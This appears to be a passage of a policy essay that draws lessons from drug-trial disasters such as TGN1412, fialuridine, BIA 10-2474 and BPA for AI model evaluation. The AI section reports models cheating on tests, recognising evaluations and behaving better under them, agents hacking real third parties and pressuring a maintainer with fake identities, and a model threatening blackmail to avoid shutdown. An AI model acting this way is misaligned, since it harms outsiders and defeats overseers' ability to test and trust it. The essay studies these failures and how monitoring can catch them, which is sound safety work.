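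The drug had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of the chemical signals that cause inflammation. All six men developed fever and low blood pressure. Under the protocol, an off-site laboratory analyzed the blood samples taken at eight hours, so the staff didn't have the results while the men were deteriorating. Within 16 hours of the infusions, all six were in intensive care with failing lungs and kidneys. All of them survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

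TeGenero had chosen the dose by the accepted method. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, equivalent to 16 milligrams per kilogram in humans after adjusting for body size. The usual safety factor of 10 would have allowed 1.6 milligrams per kilogram, but the company more cautiously used a factor of 160, which gave a dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram.

Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a presentation by an AstraZeneca scientist, shows why this was still far too much. For a man weighing 70 kilograms, the dose was 7 milligrams. In 2.5 liters of plasma, this gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar. The antibody occupies half of the available CD28 at a concentration of 1.88 nanomolar, so the share it occupied right after the infusion was roughly:

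18.7 ÷ (18.7 + 1.88) = 91 percent

Sims's fuller calculation, which allows for antibody already attached to cells, gives a receptor occupancy of 90 percent. Such high occupancy may be reasonable for a drug that blocks its receptor, but TGN1412 activated the one it bound to. To keep occupancy below 10 percent, Sims calculated a starting dose of 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of what the men received. Published experiments on human T cells, using the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived, suggested about 0.003 milligrams per kilogram, though nobody knew how the two antibodies compared in strength. TeGenero could have made both estimates without testing more animals.

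Researchers took several years to explain why the monkeys had been unharmed. Britain's medicines regulator ruled out contamination. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*, from 2008, reports that the outer part of CD28 was identical in humans and all 25 monkeys examined, although some researchers had suspected a slight difference in structure. TGN1412 attached to the monkeys' T cells about as well as to human ones, yet the monkeys' cells didn't respond. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* dates a probable explanation to 2010. In people, the drug also activated effector memory T cells, which release inflammatory signals. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, nobody knew in 2006 that these cells lack CD28 in the monkeys used for the tests.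 This explanation may be incomplete, since *Living in LALA land?* argues that researchers underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which attaches to different immune cells.

Limited knowledge largely explains the choice of species, but misjudgment also contributed. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, says that the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines and that this should have prompted more caution. Suntharalingam and colleagues say the animal tests showed no detectable inflammatory effects, so the strength of that warning is uncertain. The 10-minute intervals are easier to criticize, because even without understanding monkey immunology, anyone could have seen that treating one man and waiting a day would limit the harm to one man.

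The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) reported that the group made 22 recommendations that December. European regulators had published a draft guideline on high-risk first trials in humans by March 2007, according to the European Medicines Agency's *'First-in-man' clinical trials guideline released for public consultation* (2007). In PharmaTimes' *CHMP quick to react on first in man trials, notes MHRA official*, a British official called this speed "probably unprecedented". The final version followed that summer. Researchers also developed a better test. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* (2007) describes a way of presenting the antibody to human white blood cells in a dish that makes them release cytokines, as happened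 in the volunteers.

A trial that starts at a very low dose needs more steps. If researchers triple the dose each time, getting from 0.001 to 0.1 milligrams takes five steps, each with its own volunteers and waiting time. As Sims points out, the later doses eventually enter the active range anyway, so a trial can still be dangerous even if its first dose is safe.

### Fialuridine and delayed liver failure

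Fialuridine was a promising treatment for chronic hepatitis B. In 1993, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health began giving it to 15 patients, who were supposed to take it for 24 weeks. In the thirteenth week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure and a dangerous buildup of lactic acid. The doctors stopped the trial immediately, but the damage continued after patients stopped taking the drug. Seven patients developed severe liver toxicity. Five of them died, and the other two survived after liver transplants.

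Fialuridine resembles one of the building blocks of DNA, so cells built it into the DNA of their mitochondria, which supply most of their energy. A cell can keep working for weeks while its mitochondria fail, which explains why frequent blood tests gave little warning and why patients got worse after their last dose.

Tests in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had given no indication that fialuridine would destroy human livers. Researchers later gave the drug to woodchucks, which catch a virus closely related to hepatitis B. Woodchucks that took it for four weeks seemed healthy. When researchers extended the treatment to 12 weeks, the animals became ill after six to eight weeks and then died. The company survey showed that a one-month study catches most of the harms that animals can reveal, but it would have missed this one.

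Longer studies in the usual species might not have helped, however. Human mitochondria have a transport protein that lets fialuridine in, and rodent mitochondria appear to lack it. Nobody knew about the transporter in 1993.

Reviewers disagreed about whether the doctors had also misread earlier evidence. Some patients in previous, shorter trials had become ill or died after treatment ended, and their doctors had attributed this to hepatitis or other causes. FDA investigators thought the doctors should have been more suspicious of this pattern. In 1995, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, largely defended the conduct of the trials. Its defense was reasonable, because doctors expected liver disease in patients with hepatitis B. But for the same reason, no single death looked strange, so it was important to add up the deaths across all the trials.

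FDA's main response, proposed in 1994, addressed this problem with stricter rules on how sponsors report and analyze deaths and serious illnesses. A convincing animal test came only in 2014, 21 years after the trial, when researchers reported that fialuridine caused liver failure within two weeks in mice whose livers were made up largely of human cells.

### BIA 10-2474 and loose rules for raising the dose

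The drug BIA 10-2474 blocked the enzyme FAAH, which breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The Portuguese company Bial hoped the drug would treat pain and other conditions, and hired Biotrial, a CRO in Rennes, France, to run the first human trial. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports that volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams without serious problems before others began taking repeated doses.

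Successive groups took 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 milligrams a day for ten days. The next group took 50 milligrams a day. In January 2016, after five daily doses, one volunteer in that group went to the hospital with neurological symptoms. The next morning, staff gave the other volunteers in his group their sixth dose. He fell into a coma and later died. Mallet and colleagues report serious adverse events in six participants in total.

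The comparison with single doses was misleading. By the fifth day, each man had taken a total of 250 milligrams, two and a half times the largest single dose. This total was only slightly more than the 200 milligrams the previous group had taken over ten days, so the toxicity seems to have risen very steeply. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* suggests a threshold effect that the available data didn't predict.

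Accounts of the animal tests conflict. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review, says animals tolerated the drug adequately. Another 2026 review, *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, reports that some animals died while researchers sought the highest tolerable dose, and that others were weak and unsteady even at doses below the toxic level. Deaths at very high doses are not unusual in such studies and don't show that 50 milligrams was unsafe for people. But unsteadiness is a neurological sign, and the men in Rennes suffered brain injuries, so the unsteadiness would have justified raising the dose in smaller steps.

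The researchers also had little reason to give such high doses. A French expert committee concluded that much smaller doses, roughly 5 milligrams or less, would have blocked FAAH completely. Once a drug has fully blocked its target, a larger dose can't block it further but can start to affect other targets, which is probably what happened here. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that after nearly 18 months of investigation, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency both attributed the injuries to effects specific to BIA 10-2474, not to blocking FAAH. Trials of other FAAH drugs had stopped in the meantime, although hundreds of people had taken those drugs without similar harm.

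The drug's toxicity at 50 milligrams was unknown, and choosing that dose was a judgment the protocol allowed. Giving the sixth dose, however, was a failure to respond to a warning. French government inspectors criticized Biotrial for giving it before finding out more about the first man's condition, and for not telling the other volunteers about him.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) revised the rules that followed TGN1412 to address these problems. A sponsor must now set and justify a maximum exposure in advance. Where relevant, the maximum should reflect the level at which the drug fully blocks or activates its target. The protocol must also limit the size of each dose increase and include rules for stopping. Researchers should review the data from earlier parts of a combined trial before starting the next part, and should not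 compromise safety for speed or convenience.

### How long the rules took

| Drug | Harm in people | Probable explanation | Main change in the rules | Time from harm to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terfenadine | Case published in 1990 | 1993: blocked potassium channel | ICH guidelines on QT testing, 2005 | 15 years |
| Fialuridine | June 1993 | 1995: damaged mitochondria | FDA proposal on safety reporting, 1994 | About 1 year, but 21 years until the mouse test |
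| TGN1412 | March 2006 | 2010: effector memory T cells | EU guideline on first human trials, 2007 | 16 months |
| BIA 10-2474 | January 2016 | 2017: effects on other targets | Revised EU guideline, July 2017 | 18 months, plus 6 until it took effect |

The changes that restricted how researchers conduct a trial came quickly, while those that required new ways of detecting a hazard took longer. Regulators ordered lower doses and longer intervals three years before anyone had a good explanation of why TGN1412 had harmed the men. For terfenadine, they needed a measurement that worked across many kinds of drugs, evidence that it predicted dangerous heart rhythms, and agreement between countries.

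Publicity probably also mattered. Six young men were in intensive care on the same night, which required an immediate response. But terfenadine's victims were scattered among millions of users, and many doctors would have blamed an underlying heart problem.

### Bisphenol A and the case against GLP

Everyone eventually agreed that each of these drugs had hurt people, but scientists have argued for nearly thirty years about whether bisphenol A (BPA) is hazardous at ordinary exposures. Much of that argument has been about whether GLP helps regulators detect such a hazard.

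Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in hard, clear plastics and the linings of food cans, and small amounts get into food. It weakly mimics the hormone estrogen. In 1997, Frederick vom Saal's group at the University of Missouri reported that male mice exposed in the womb to 2 or 20 micrograms per kilogram a day had enlarged prostates as adults. The EPA's safe daily limit at the time was 50 micrograms per kilogram.

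Dozens of academic groups then reported other effects at low doses. But when FDA drafted an assessment in 2008, it relied mainly on two large studies by Rochelle Tyl and colleagues at RTI, a contract research institute. The plastics industry funded both studies, which followed GLP and covered more than one generation of animals. The highest dose at which Tyl's group found no harm was 5 milligrams per kilogram a day, 2,500 times the lower dose in the Missouri experiment. FDA concluded that BPA in food packaging was safe. Its science board objected that the draft had wrongly excluded many academic studies.

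John Peterson Myers, vom Saal and more than thirty colleagues argued in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data* (2009) that governments had introduced GLP to prevent fraud like Industrial Bio-Test's, and that compliance doesn't make a method sensitive or modern. Many of them were defending academic studies they had conducted themselves. Tyl had used a rat strain that responds weakly to estrogen. In her mouse study, even the untreated males had unusually heavy prostates, and the critics suspected that the laboratory had weighed some surrounding tissue as well, which would make a small change in the prostate harder to see. They thought regulators should give more weight to peer review and to whether independent laboratories could repeat a finding.

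Tyl replied the same year in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation and Risk Assessment*. She argued that the academic experiments were useful for generating hypotheses but often unsuitable for setting limits. Many used few animals and only one or two doses, and some injected BPA although people mostly swallow it. Her own studies used large groups and many doses, and gave BPA by mouth. Scientists at the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, added that GLP records let a regulator check the data behind a conclusion, which journal articles usually don't allow.

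These are good points, especially the one about injection. The gut and liver inactivate most of the BPA that people swallow, so an injected dose can produce much higher levels of the active chemical in the blood. Small experiments are also more likely to mislead when journals prefer positive results. But even a large, well-documented study needs a positive control to show that it is sensitive enough. Tyl's mouse study used the natural estrogen estradiol as its positive control, and the estradiol had clear effects. The critics answered that the dose was so high that this proved little about the study's sensitivity to weak estrogens. By then the dispute was about the right question, which was how small an effect the experiment could have detected.

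### CLARITY-BPA

FDA, the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences and the National Toxicology Program tried to settle the dispute with one large joint experiment, CLARITY-BPA. FDA's toxicology center in Arkansas ran a two-year GLP study in rats, known as the core study, and supplied animals and tissues from the same experiment to 14 academic groups. The academics could look for the effects they considered important, which a standard study would leave out.

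The rats received one of five doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram a day, some only until weaning and others for their whole lives. Two further groups received a synthetic estrogen as a positive control. The academic groups worked on coded samples and had to submit their data before they learned which treatment each animal had received. These rules were stricter than those of most university research, and they answered the common objection that academics find what they expect.

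The core study, published in 2018, found few differences between the treated and untreated rats, and its scientists judged most of them hard to distinguish from normal variation. The main exception was an increase in mammary tumors among females that received the lowest dose until weaning. The increase didn't appear in females on higher doses or in those that received the lowest dose for life. FDA said the results supported its view that approved uses of BPA were safe.

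Many of the academics drew the opposite conclusion. *Data integration, analysis, and interpretation of eight academic CLARITY-BPA studies* (Heindel et al., 2020) reported harmful effects in several organs, including the brain, prostate, ovary, mammary gland and heart. Many of these appeared at the lowest dose, 2.5 micrograms, and some disappeared at higher doses. Heindel and colleagues considered the effects real and relevant to health because different laboratories had found low-dose effects in animals from the same experiment.

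The two sides disagreed mainly about effects that don't grow with the dose. Toxicologists usually expect a larger dose to do more damage, so they treat an effect that appears only at the lowest dose as probably due to chance. But a small amount of a hormone can stimulate a tissue while a large amount makes the tissue less responsive, so the academics didn't find such a pattern suspicious.

However, chance could easily explain the mammary tumors. Suppose a study examines 20 organs in both sexes, at five doses and under two dosing schedules. That makes 400 comparisons with the control group, and even if BPA did nothing, about 20 of them would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The academic studies also measured many things, so they have the same problem. The two sides hadn't agreed before the experiment which low-dose effects would count as harm, or whether an effect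 had to appear at neighboring doses, so each could apply its own standard to the results. In 2021, the National Toxicology Program published a compendium of the findings instead of a joint verdict.

The critics also doubted that the core study could have detected much. It used a strain of rat that they considered insensitive to estrogen. It delivered BPA through a stomach tube, which is stressful and might disturb hormones in every group, including the controls. In an earlier study at the same center, untreated rats had traces of BPA in their blood. If that happened again, the controls had been exposed to BPA too. The synthetic estrogen did produce effects, mostly at the higher of its two doses, so the rats could respond to estrogen, but it remains unclear whether they could reveal the effects of something much weaker.

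In 2023, after a systematic review that included academic studies, the EU's food safety regulator, EFSA, cut the tolerable daily intake of BPA from 4 micrograms per kilogram to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. It based the new limit on changes in immune cells in mice. The European Medicines Agency and Germany's BfR both disagreed with its methods, and BfR proposed a limit 1,000 times higher. The EU still banned BPA from most food-contact materials in December 2024, 27 years after the Missouri experiment.

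The evidence doesn't settle whether BPA is harmful at low doses. If it is, the standard studies missed the harm because they took a fixed list of measurements and used insensitive animals, and because regulators let compliance with GLP decide which studies counted. If it isn't, the mistake was reading too much into small experiments and scattered results. Either way, the critics were right that FDA had treated compliance with GLP, a rule about how studies are conducted, as evidence that their methods were valid.

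These missed hazards don't justify less procedure. Regulators found academic findings on BPA hard to use partly because they couldn't inspect the raw data, whereas the chlorpyrifos critics could make their case from the records of a GLP study. CLARITY-BPA showed that researchers can choose unusual measurements and still accept coded samples, animals from a common supply and a deadline for depositing their data.

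## Leaving room for unplanned search in AI evaluation

Toxicologists can generally assume that a properly stored chemical will keep the same composition, won't detect that it is being tested, and won't act to escape the laboratory. AI models can violate all three assumptions, and an evaluator using a fixed set of tests may not notice, because whoever wrote the tests probably made the same assumptions.

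Barnett and Thiergart (*Declare and Justify*, 2024) argue that regulators should require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Examples include the assumptions that the developer has thought of every serious threat, that the test tasks are good substitutes for real ones, and that the testers have brought out the model's full abilities. They thought developers couldn't yet justify many of these. The assumptions borrowed from toxicology are more basic, and much of the evidence against them is recent.

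### Models that change after the test

After an evaluation, a developer can update a model, connect it to a search engine, let it handle longer documents or allow customers to train it further. AISI suggests testing again after significant changes like these. It also suggests testing when a model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, which can happen during training. Another occasion for testing is when outsiders find ways to get more out of existing models, for example by releasing new software for running agents. Toxicology has no real parallel to this last case, because outsiders' discoveries don't make a stored chemical more toxic.

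AISI's list is based on reasoning about when risk is likely to rise, not on measurements of how much test results change over time. It helps an evaluator decide when to test again but doesn't show how long an old result stays reliable.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behavior. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model with this ability that can also deceive could look harmless in testing and behave differently afterwards. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, writes that such a model might underperform on tests of ability or act more cooperatively than usual in tests of conduct. Both would make the model look safer than it is, so the errors wouldn't cancel out.

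*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's chief executive (Hobbhahn, 2025), reports awareness of being tested at rates of 1 to 2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the grading script or reasoned about what the grader wanted. Apollo had earlier concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 "often" knew when it was in an alignment test, which is hard to reconcile with 1 to 2 percent unless the measures differed. The rates may miss models that recognize a test without mentioning it.

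The better evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested. According to Hobbhahn, covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. A fixed test that a model recognizes will therefore tend to underestimate how often the model misbehaves.

A model can also aim for the score instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

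| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond the suite's reliable range |

The estimates range from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

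METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. The 11.3-hour figure, scored under METR's standard rule, can be compared with earlier models' scores, but it doesn't show whether a model that cheated on a long task could have completed it honestly. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The fixed tests followed a clear procedure but weren't enough to establish this, so METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

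### Models that act outside the laboratory

The hacking test behind the Hugging Face attack was ExploitGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had helped develop. One of them, Jingxuan He, told Doan and Anderson in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that the team had expected models to look for shortcuts and had built a way to detect them. Earlier models had cheated only within the isolated test environment and the materials provided, and the benchmark's designers had not planned for an attack on another company.

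Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testing organizations also found models trying to compromise third parties' systems in July, sometimes successfully. Irregular, a security-testing contractor, ran some of the 2026 tests in which models reached real companies. Mowshowitz's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three such cases. If each case was a separate run, someone reading transcripts at random would have to read about 89,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

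AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows a much higher rate. It describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on two simulated networks. The staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see what the models could do at their best. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

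Suppose an evaluator had checked this evaluation by reading 10 of the 122 transcripts at random. The earlier formula, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives a 43 percent chance of missing all ten affected runs. The formula assumes a very large collection, however, and a reader who never picks the same transcript twice does slightly better:

(112 × 111 × … × 103) ÷ (122 × 121 × … × 113) = 41 percent

The reader would need 31 transcripts, about a quarter of the total, to bring the chance of missing the behavior below 5 percent. Choosing transcripts by model would also have helped. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, apparently in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. A reader who picked ten Mythos 5 transcripts at random would have had only about a 7 percent chance of missing the behavior, but nobody knew in advance which model to concentrate on.

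AISI instead found the problem through its general security monitoring, which flagged unusual data leaving a test system on July 28. The team reviewed what the agent had been doing and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25. AISI is now introducing monitoring designed for the evaluation, which could have caught the activity earlier.

The figure of 10 in 122, or about 8 percent, isn't a reliable general rate of misbehavior, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs also weren't independent, because an agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. A toxicologist, by contrast, can house rats separately and be fairly confident that they won't influence one another's results.

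The evaluation's design also contributed to the misbehavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt misled the agent into thinking it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive outsiders. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. An agent that mistakes real people for part of a test might behave worse than it would in ordinary use, whereas the usual concern about evaluation awareness is that agents behave better when they think they are being tested.

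AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

### The argument against testing only the final version

Outside evaluators have usually received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) claims that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It gives three general reasons why testing the final version isn't enough: a model can do harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it was preparing to work as an embedded evaluator and signed an agreement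 with OpenAI seven weeks later.

Apollo is right about the timing. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the attack involved both a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. An evaluator who first saw the unreleased model just before launch would have seen it after the attack. Hobbhahn told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

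But testing the final version did reveal some of the tendencies behind the attack. On June 26, METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, including the high rate of cheating and examples of the model concealing misbehavior, some from incidents OpenAI had shared. Twelve days later, on July 8, OpenAI started the experiments that led to the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues. METR's findings were only a partial warning, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran few of the agents in the attack and METR's post didn't assess the unreleased model.

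METR's tests also couldn't have shown what hundreds of agents would do together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Many of those that tried to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and some agents discovered that they could communicate. An evaluator could create similar conditions for the final version of a model by running many agents in a properly isolated network and deliberately making some tasks impossible. AISI tested no early versions and still saw one agent build on another's work. This part of the problem depends more on how the test is designed than on which version is tested.

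The Hugging Face attack also happened during an evaluation, so holding more evaluations earlier would not have been enough without someone watching them. The agents set up their main message board on the evening of July 8, and the attack began on July 11. A person with access to the live runs and authority to stop them would have had more than two days to act. An embedded evaluator who only read end-of-week reports could easily have missed the whole episode.

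The best evidence for Apollo's view may be the incidents during training before July, which Wijk and colleagues mention but their investigation didn't cover. An outsider with continuous access to training might have recognized these as a warning, while one who tested only finished models would have known about them only if OpenAI had shared them.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a more careful argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Apollo reasons that a scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses its moments well and people can't understand its reasoning. It might show its intentions partway through training and hide them by the end, in which case evaluators should test intermediate versions. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this but considers it likely.

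The Hugging Face agents are a poor example of such a model. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and METR had described GPT-5.6 Sol's undesirable tendencies as fairly overt. The incident is good evidence for testing unreleased models and watching them closely, but much weaker evidence that training teaches models to hide. METR does say, however, that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer of these tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Testing a finished model from outside can't settle whether this has happened.

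### A procedure for combining fixed tests with search

An evaluator can send a developer a fixed set of tests to run on intermediate versions of a model, or investigate those versions directly. Apollo calls direct investigation strictly more useful, because the evaluator can follow up on what it finds. But if every evaluator investigates differently, nobody can tell whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's. An evaluation should therefore include both fixed tests and direct investigation. The procedure below is a suggestion based on laboratory practice and the AI cases above.

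1. **A fixed set for comparison.** Every model gets the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same scoring. The study plan lists the assumptions behind them, as Barnett and Thiergart recommend, such as "agents in different runs cannot communicate." The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would help with this part, although it covers only automated evaluations.
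2. **A reserved share of expert time.** Before testing starts, the organization sets aside hours in which senior researchers can follow up on anything odd. The manager can't use those hours to finish the fixed tests. A third of senior time seems a reasonable start, but there is no good evidence for any particular share.
3. **A duty to report unexpected behavior.** Anyone who sees a model do something surprising tells a named person the same day, without first deciding whether it matters. That person records the report and the response. If the model has affected an outsider, the organization informs them too, as AISI did with the users of the software platform GitHub.
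4. **A rule for stopping.** Certain events stop every run immediately, such as contact with any system not on an approved list. The most junior person on duty can apply this rule without asking permission. Open search also stops when its reserved hours run out, so that nobody keeps going until something dramatic turns up.
5. **A revision date.** The fixed set expires on a date that the organization chooses in advance. After that, nobody can use it for a new evaluation until someone has reviewed its tasks and assumptions.

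OpenAI's agreement with METR already includes something like the second element. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can revise its searches as it learns more. ITPro quotes OpenAI's hope that its evaluators will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated."

The stopping rule is partly a response to the French trial of BIA 10-2474, in which staff gave the other volunteers a sixth dose while one was in the hospital. If a protocol doesn't specify in advance when to stop, staff have to decide after something has gone wrong, when they are busy and may not want to lose the study.

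The revision date matters because drug regulators took up to 15 years to change their testing rules after the cases described earlier, and AI tests go out of date much faster. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model had scored 75 percent on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to human experts' 79 percent. Three months is probably a sensible limit for a test of fast-improving abilities, and a year may be fine for abilities that change slowly.

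### An invented evaluation

Everything in this example is invented, including the results. A third-party evaluator has four weeks to assess how well a new model can hack into computer systems. The team consists of two junior evaluators, an engineer and two senior researchers, who divide 580 hours of work as follows:

| Work | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the study plan and stopping rule | Senior researchers | 30 |
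| Set up and run the fixed tests | Engineer | 80 |
| Watch the live runs | Junior evaluators | 70 |
| Read transcripts | Junior evaluators | 130 |
| Supervise and interpret the fixed tests | Senior researchers | 50 |
| Follow up on reports of unexpected behavior | Senior researchers | 40 |
| Open search | Senior researchers | 100 |
| Write the report and revise the fixed set | Senior researchers | 80 |

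The fixed set has 60 tasks, and the engineer runs each one ten times on a closed network. The model succeeds in 324 of the 600 runs, or 54 percent, compared with 41 percent for the developer's previous model. The junior evaluators read 260 transcripts, spending half an hour on each. They choose one from each task, another 100 at random, and 100 that software has flagged.

On the third day, a junior evaluator notices that the model, stuck on a task, has started looking for files that other runs might have left behind. Her score sheet has no place for this, but she reports it. The model hasn't contacted anything outside the approved systems, so the stopping rule pauses only that task. A senior researcher spends 15 hours investigating and finds that a configuration error has made the task impossible. The team excludes the task's ten runs, all of which failed, and records the reason. The score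 rises to 324 out of 590, or 55 percent.

The impossible task was a mistake, but the model's response to it raises the question of whether the model looks for help from other agents whenever it gets stuck, which the fixed set can't answer. The two researchers spend 30 hours of their open search trying different situations by hand. They spend the other 70 building a controlled comparison, planting files that appear to come from another agent. The model uses the files in 2 of 40 runs when the task is solvable and 14 of 40 when it is impossible, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

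The researchers run out of hours before they can test whether two agents working at the same time would cooperate, so they list this in their report as an unanswered question. They then replace 20 of the 60 tasks, add the new comparison to the fixed set, and set the revised version to expire in three months.

Open search took a third of the senior researchers' time and 17 percent of the total. The evaluator could have spent those hours making the score more precise. If the runs are independent, running every task 20 times instead of 10 would have reduced the standard error from about 2 percentage points to 1.4. That would have been useful if the new model had scored very close to the old one, but the gap was 13 points or more, so the researchers learned much more from the search.

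### Comparing and delegating open search

One objection is that open search produces anecdotes instead of measurements. If one model's report contains three alarming findings and another's contains none, the first model may be more dangerous, or a better researcher may have tested it.

AISI itself made a similar criticism of scheming tests in July 2025. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes AISI's complaint that many of the tests rested on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. AISI compared them with studies from the 1970s in which researchers misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. The article also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which a model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Much of the press coverage didn't make clear that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly.

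The objection holds for the raw results. Researchers should report how many attempts they made, and nobody should rank models by the number of strange observations. But a researcher can use a strange observation to design a controlled test, as in the invented example, and other evaluators can then run that test on other models. The comparison has to wait until the next round of evaluation, when an old model may no longer be available. This is another reason for developers to preserve the versions that evaluators have tested.

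Evaluators could also direct part of the search at the same claims for every model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organizing evaluations around confirming or disproving developers' safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) suggests four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the people and systems that control it:

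- Training did not reward it.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies much the same list to its work at OpenAI. Two evaluators could use different methods and still give comparable answers about whether a claim held up. But people can't write claims about hazards they haven't thought of, so a few of the reserved hours should not be tied to any claim.

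Delegation is a more serious problem, because junior staff probably can't decide which odd result deserves 70 hours, and many organizations have few people who can. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) adds that evaluators need to examine everything an agent did, not just whether it succeeded, and are struggling with the volume. The work is also expensive. On one hacking benchmark, several agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits to evaluate, not including the engineers' time.

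But junior staff can do much of the work around the search, such as repeating a test under a written procedure once a senior researcher has found an effect. In the hypothetical evaluation, junior evaluators provide 200 of the 580 hours, and the discovery begins with one of them. An organization that punished false alarms would lose most of this benefit.

### Training against the fixed tests

The opposite objection is that fixed tests are the weak part, because developers will train models to pass them. Even an honest developer with no access to the questions will get a score that overstates the model's ability if it tests many versions and keeps the one with the best result.

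Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 10 percent of runs, and tests each version 50 times. A typical version will misbehave in about 5 runs. The version with the best result will usually misbehave in only one or two, an average rate of about 3 percent, even though it is no safer than the others. If the developer publishes that result, the published rate will, on average, be less than a third of the real one.

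Apollo's paper on training runs raises a similar concern about repeated fixes. A developer who notices worrying reasoning may train the model on more acceptable examples, then do the same the next time. Each fix may be reasonable, but after enough of them the model may have learned mainly to avoid what the developer notices. Apollo suggests that developers keep a log of each intervention and what prompted it, and share a version of the log with outside reviewers. An evaluator with this log could count the versions and fixes behind a good score.

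Evaluators can limit the problem by keeping tasks secret, running the tests themselves and replacing some tasks at each revision. Replacements can be expensive. One evaluator told Axios that responsibly testing whether a model could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws would require buying information about them, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty new tasks at that price would cost $1 million to $2 million, so most evaluators will need to build artificial flaws instead and accept some loss of realism.

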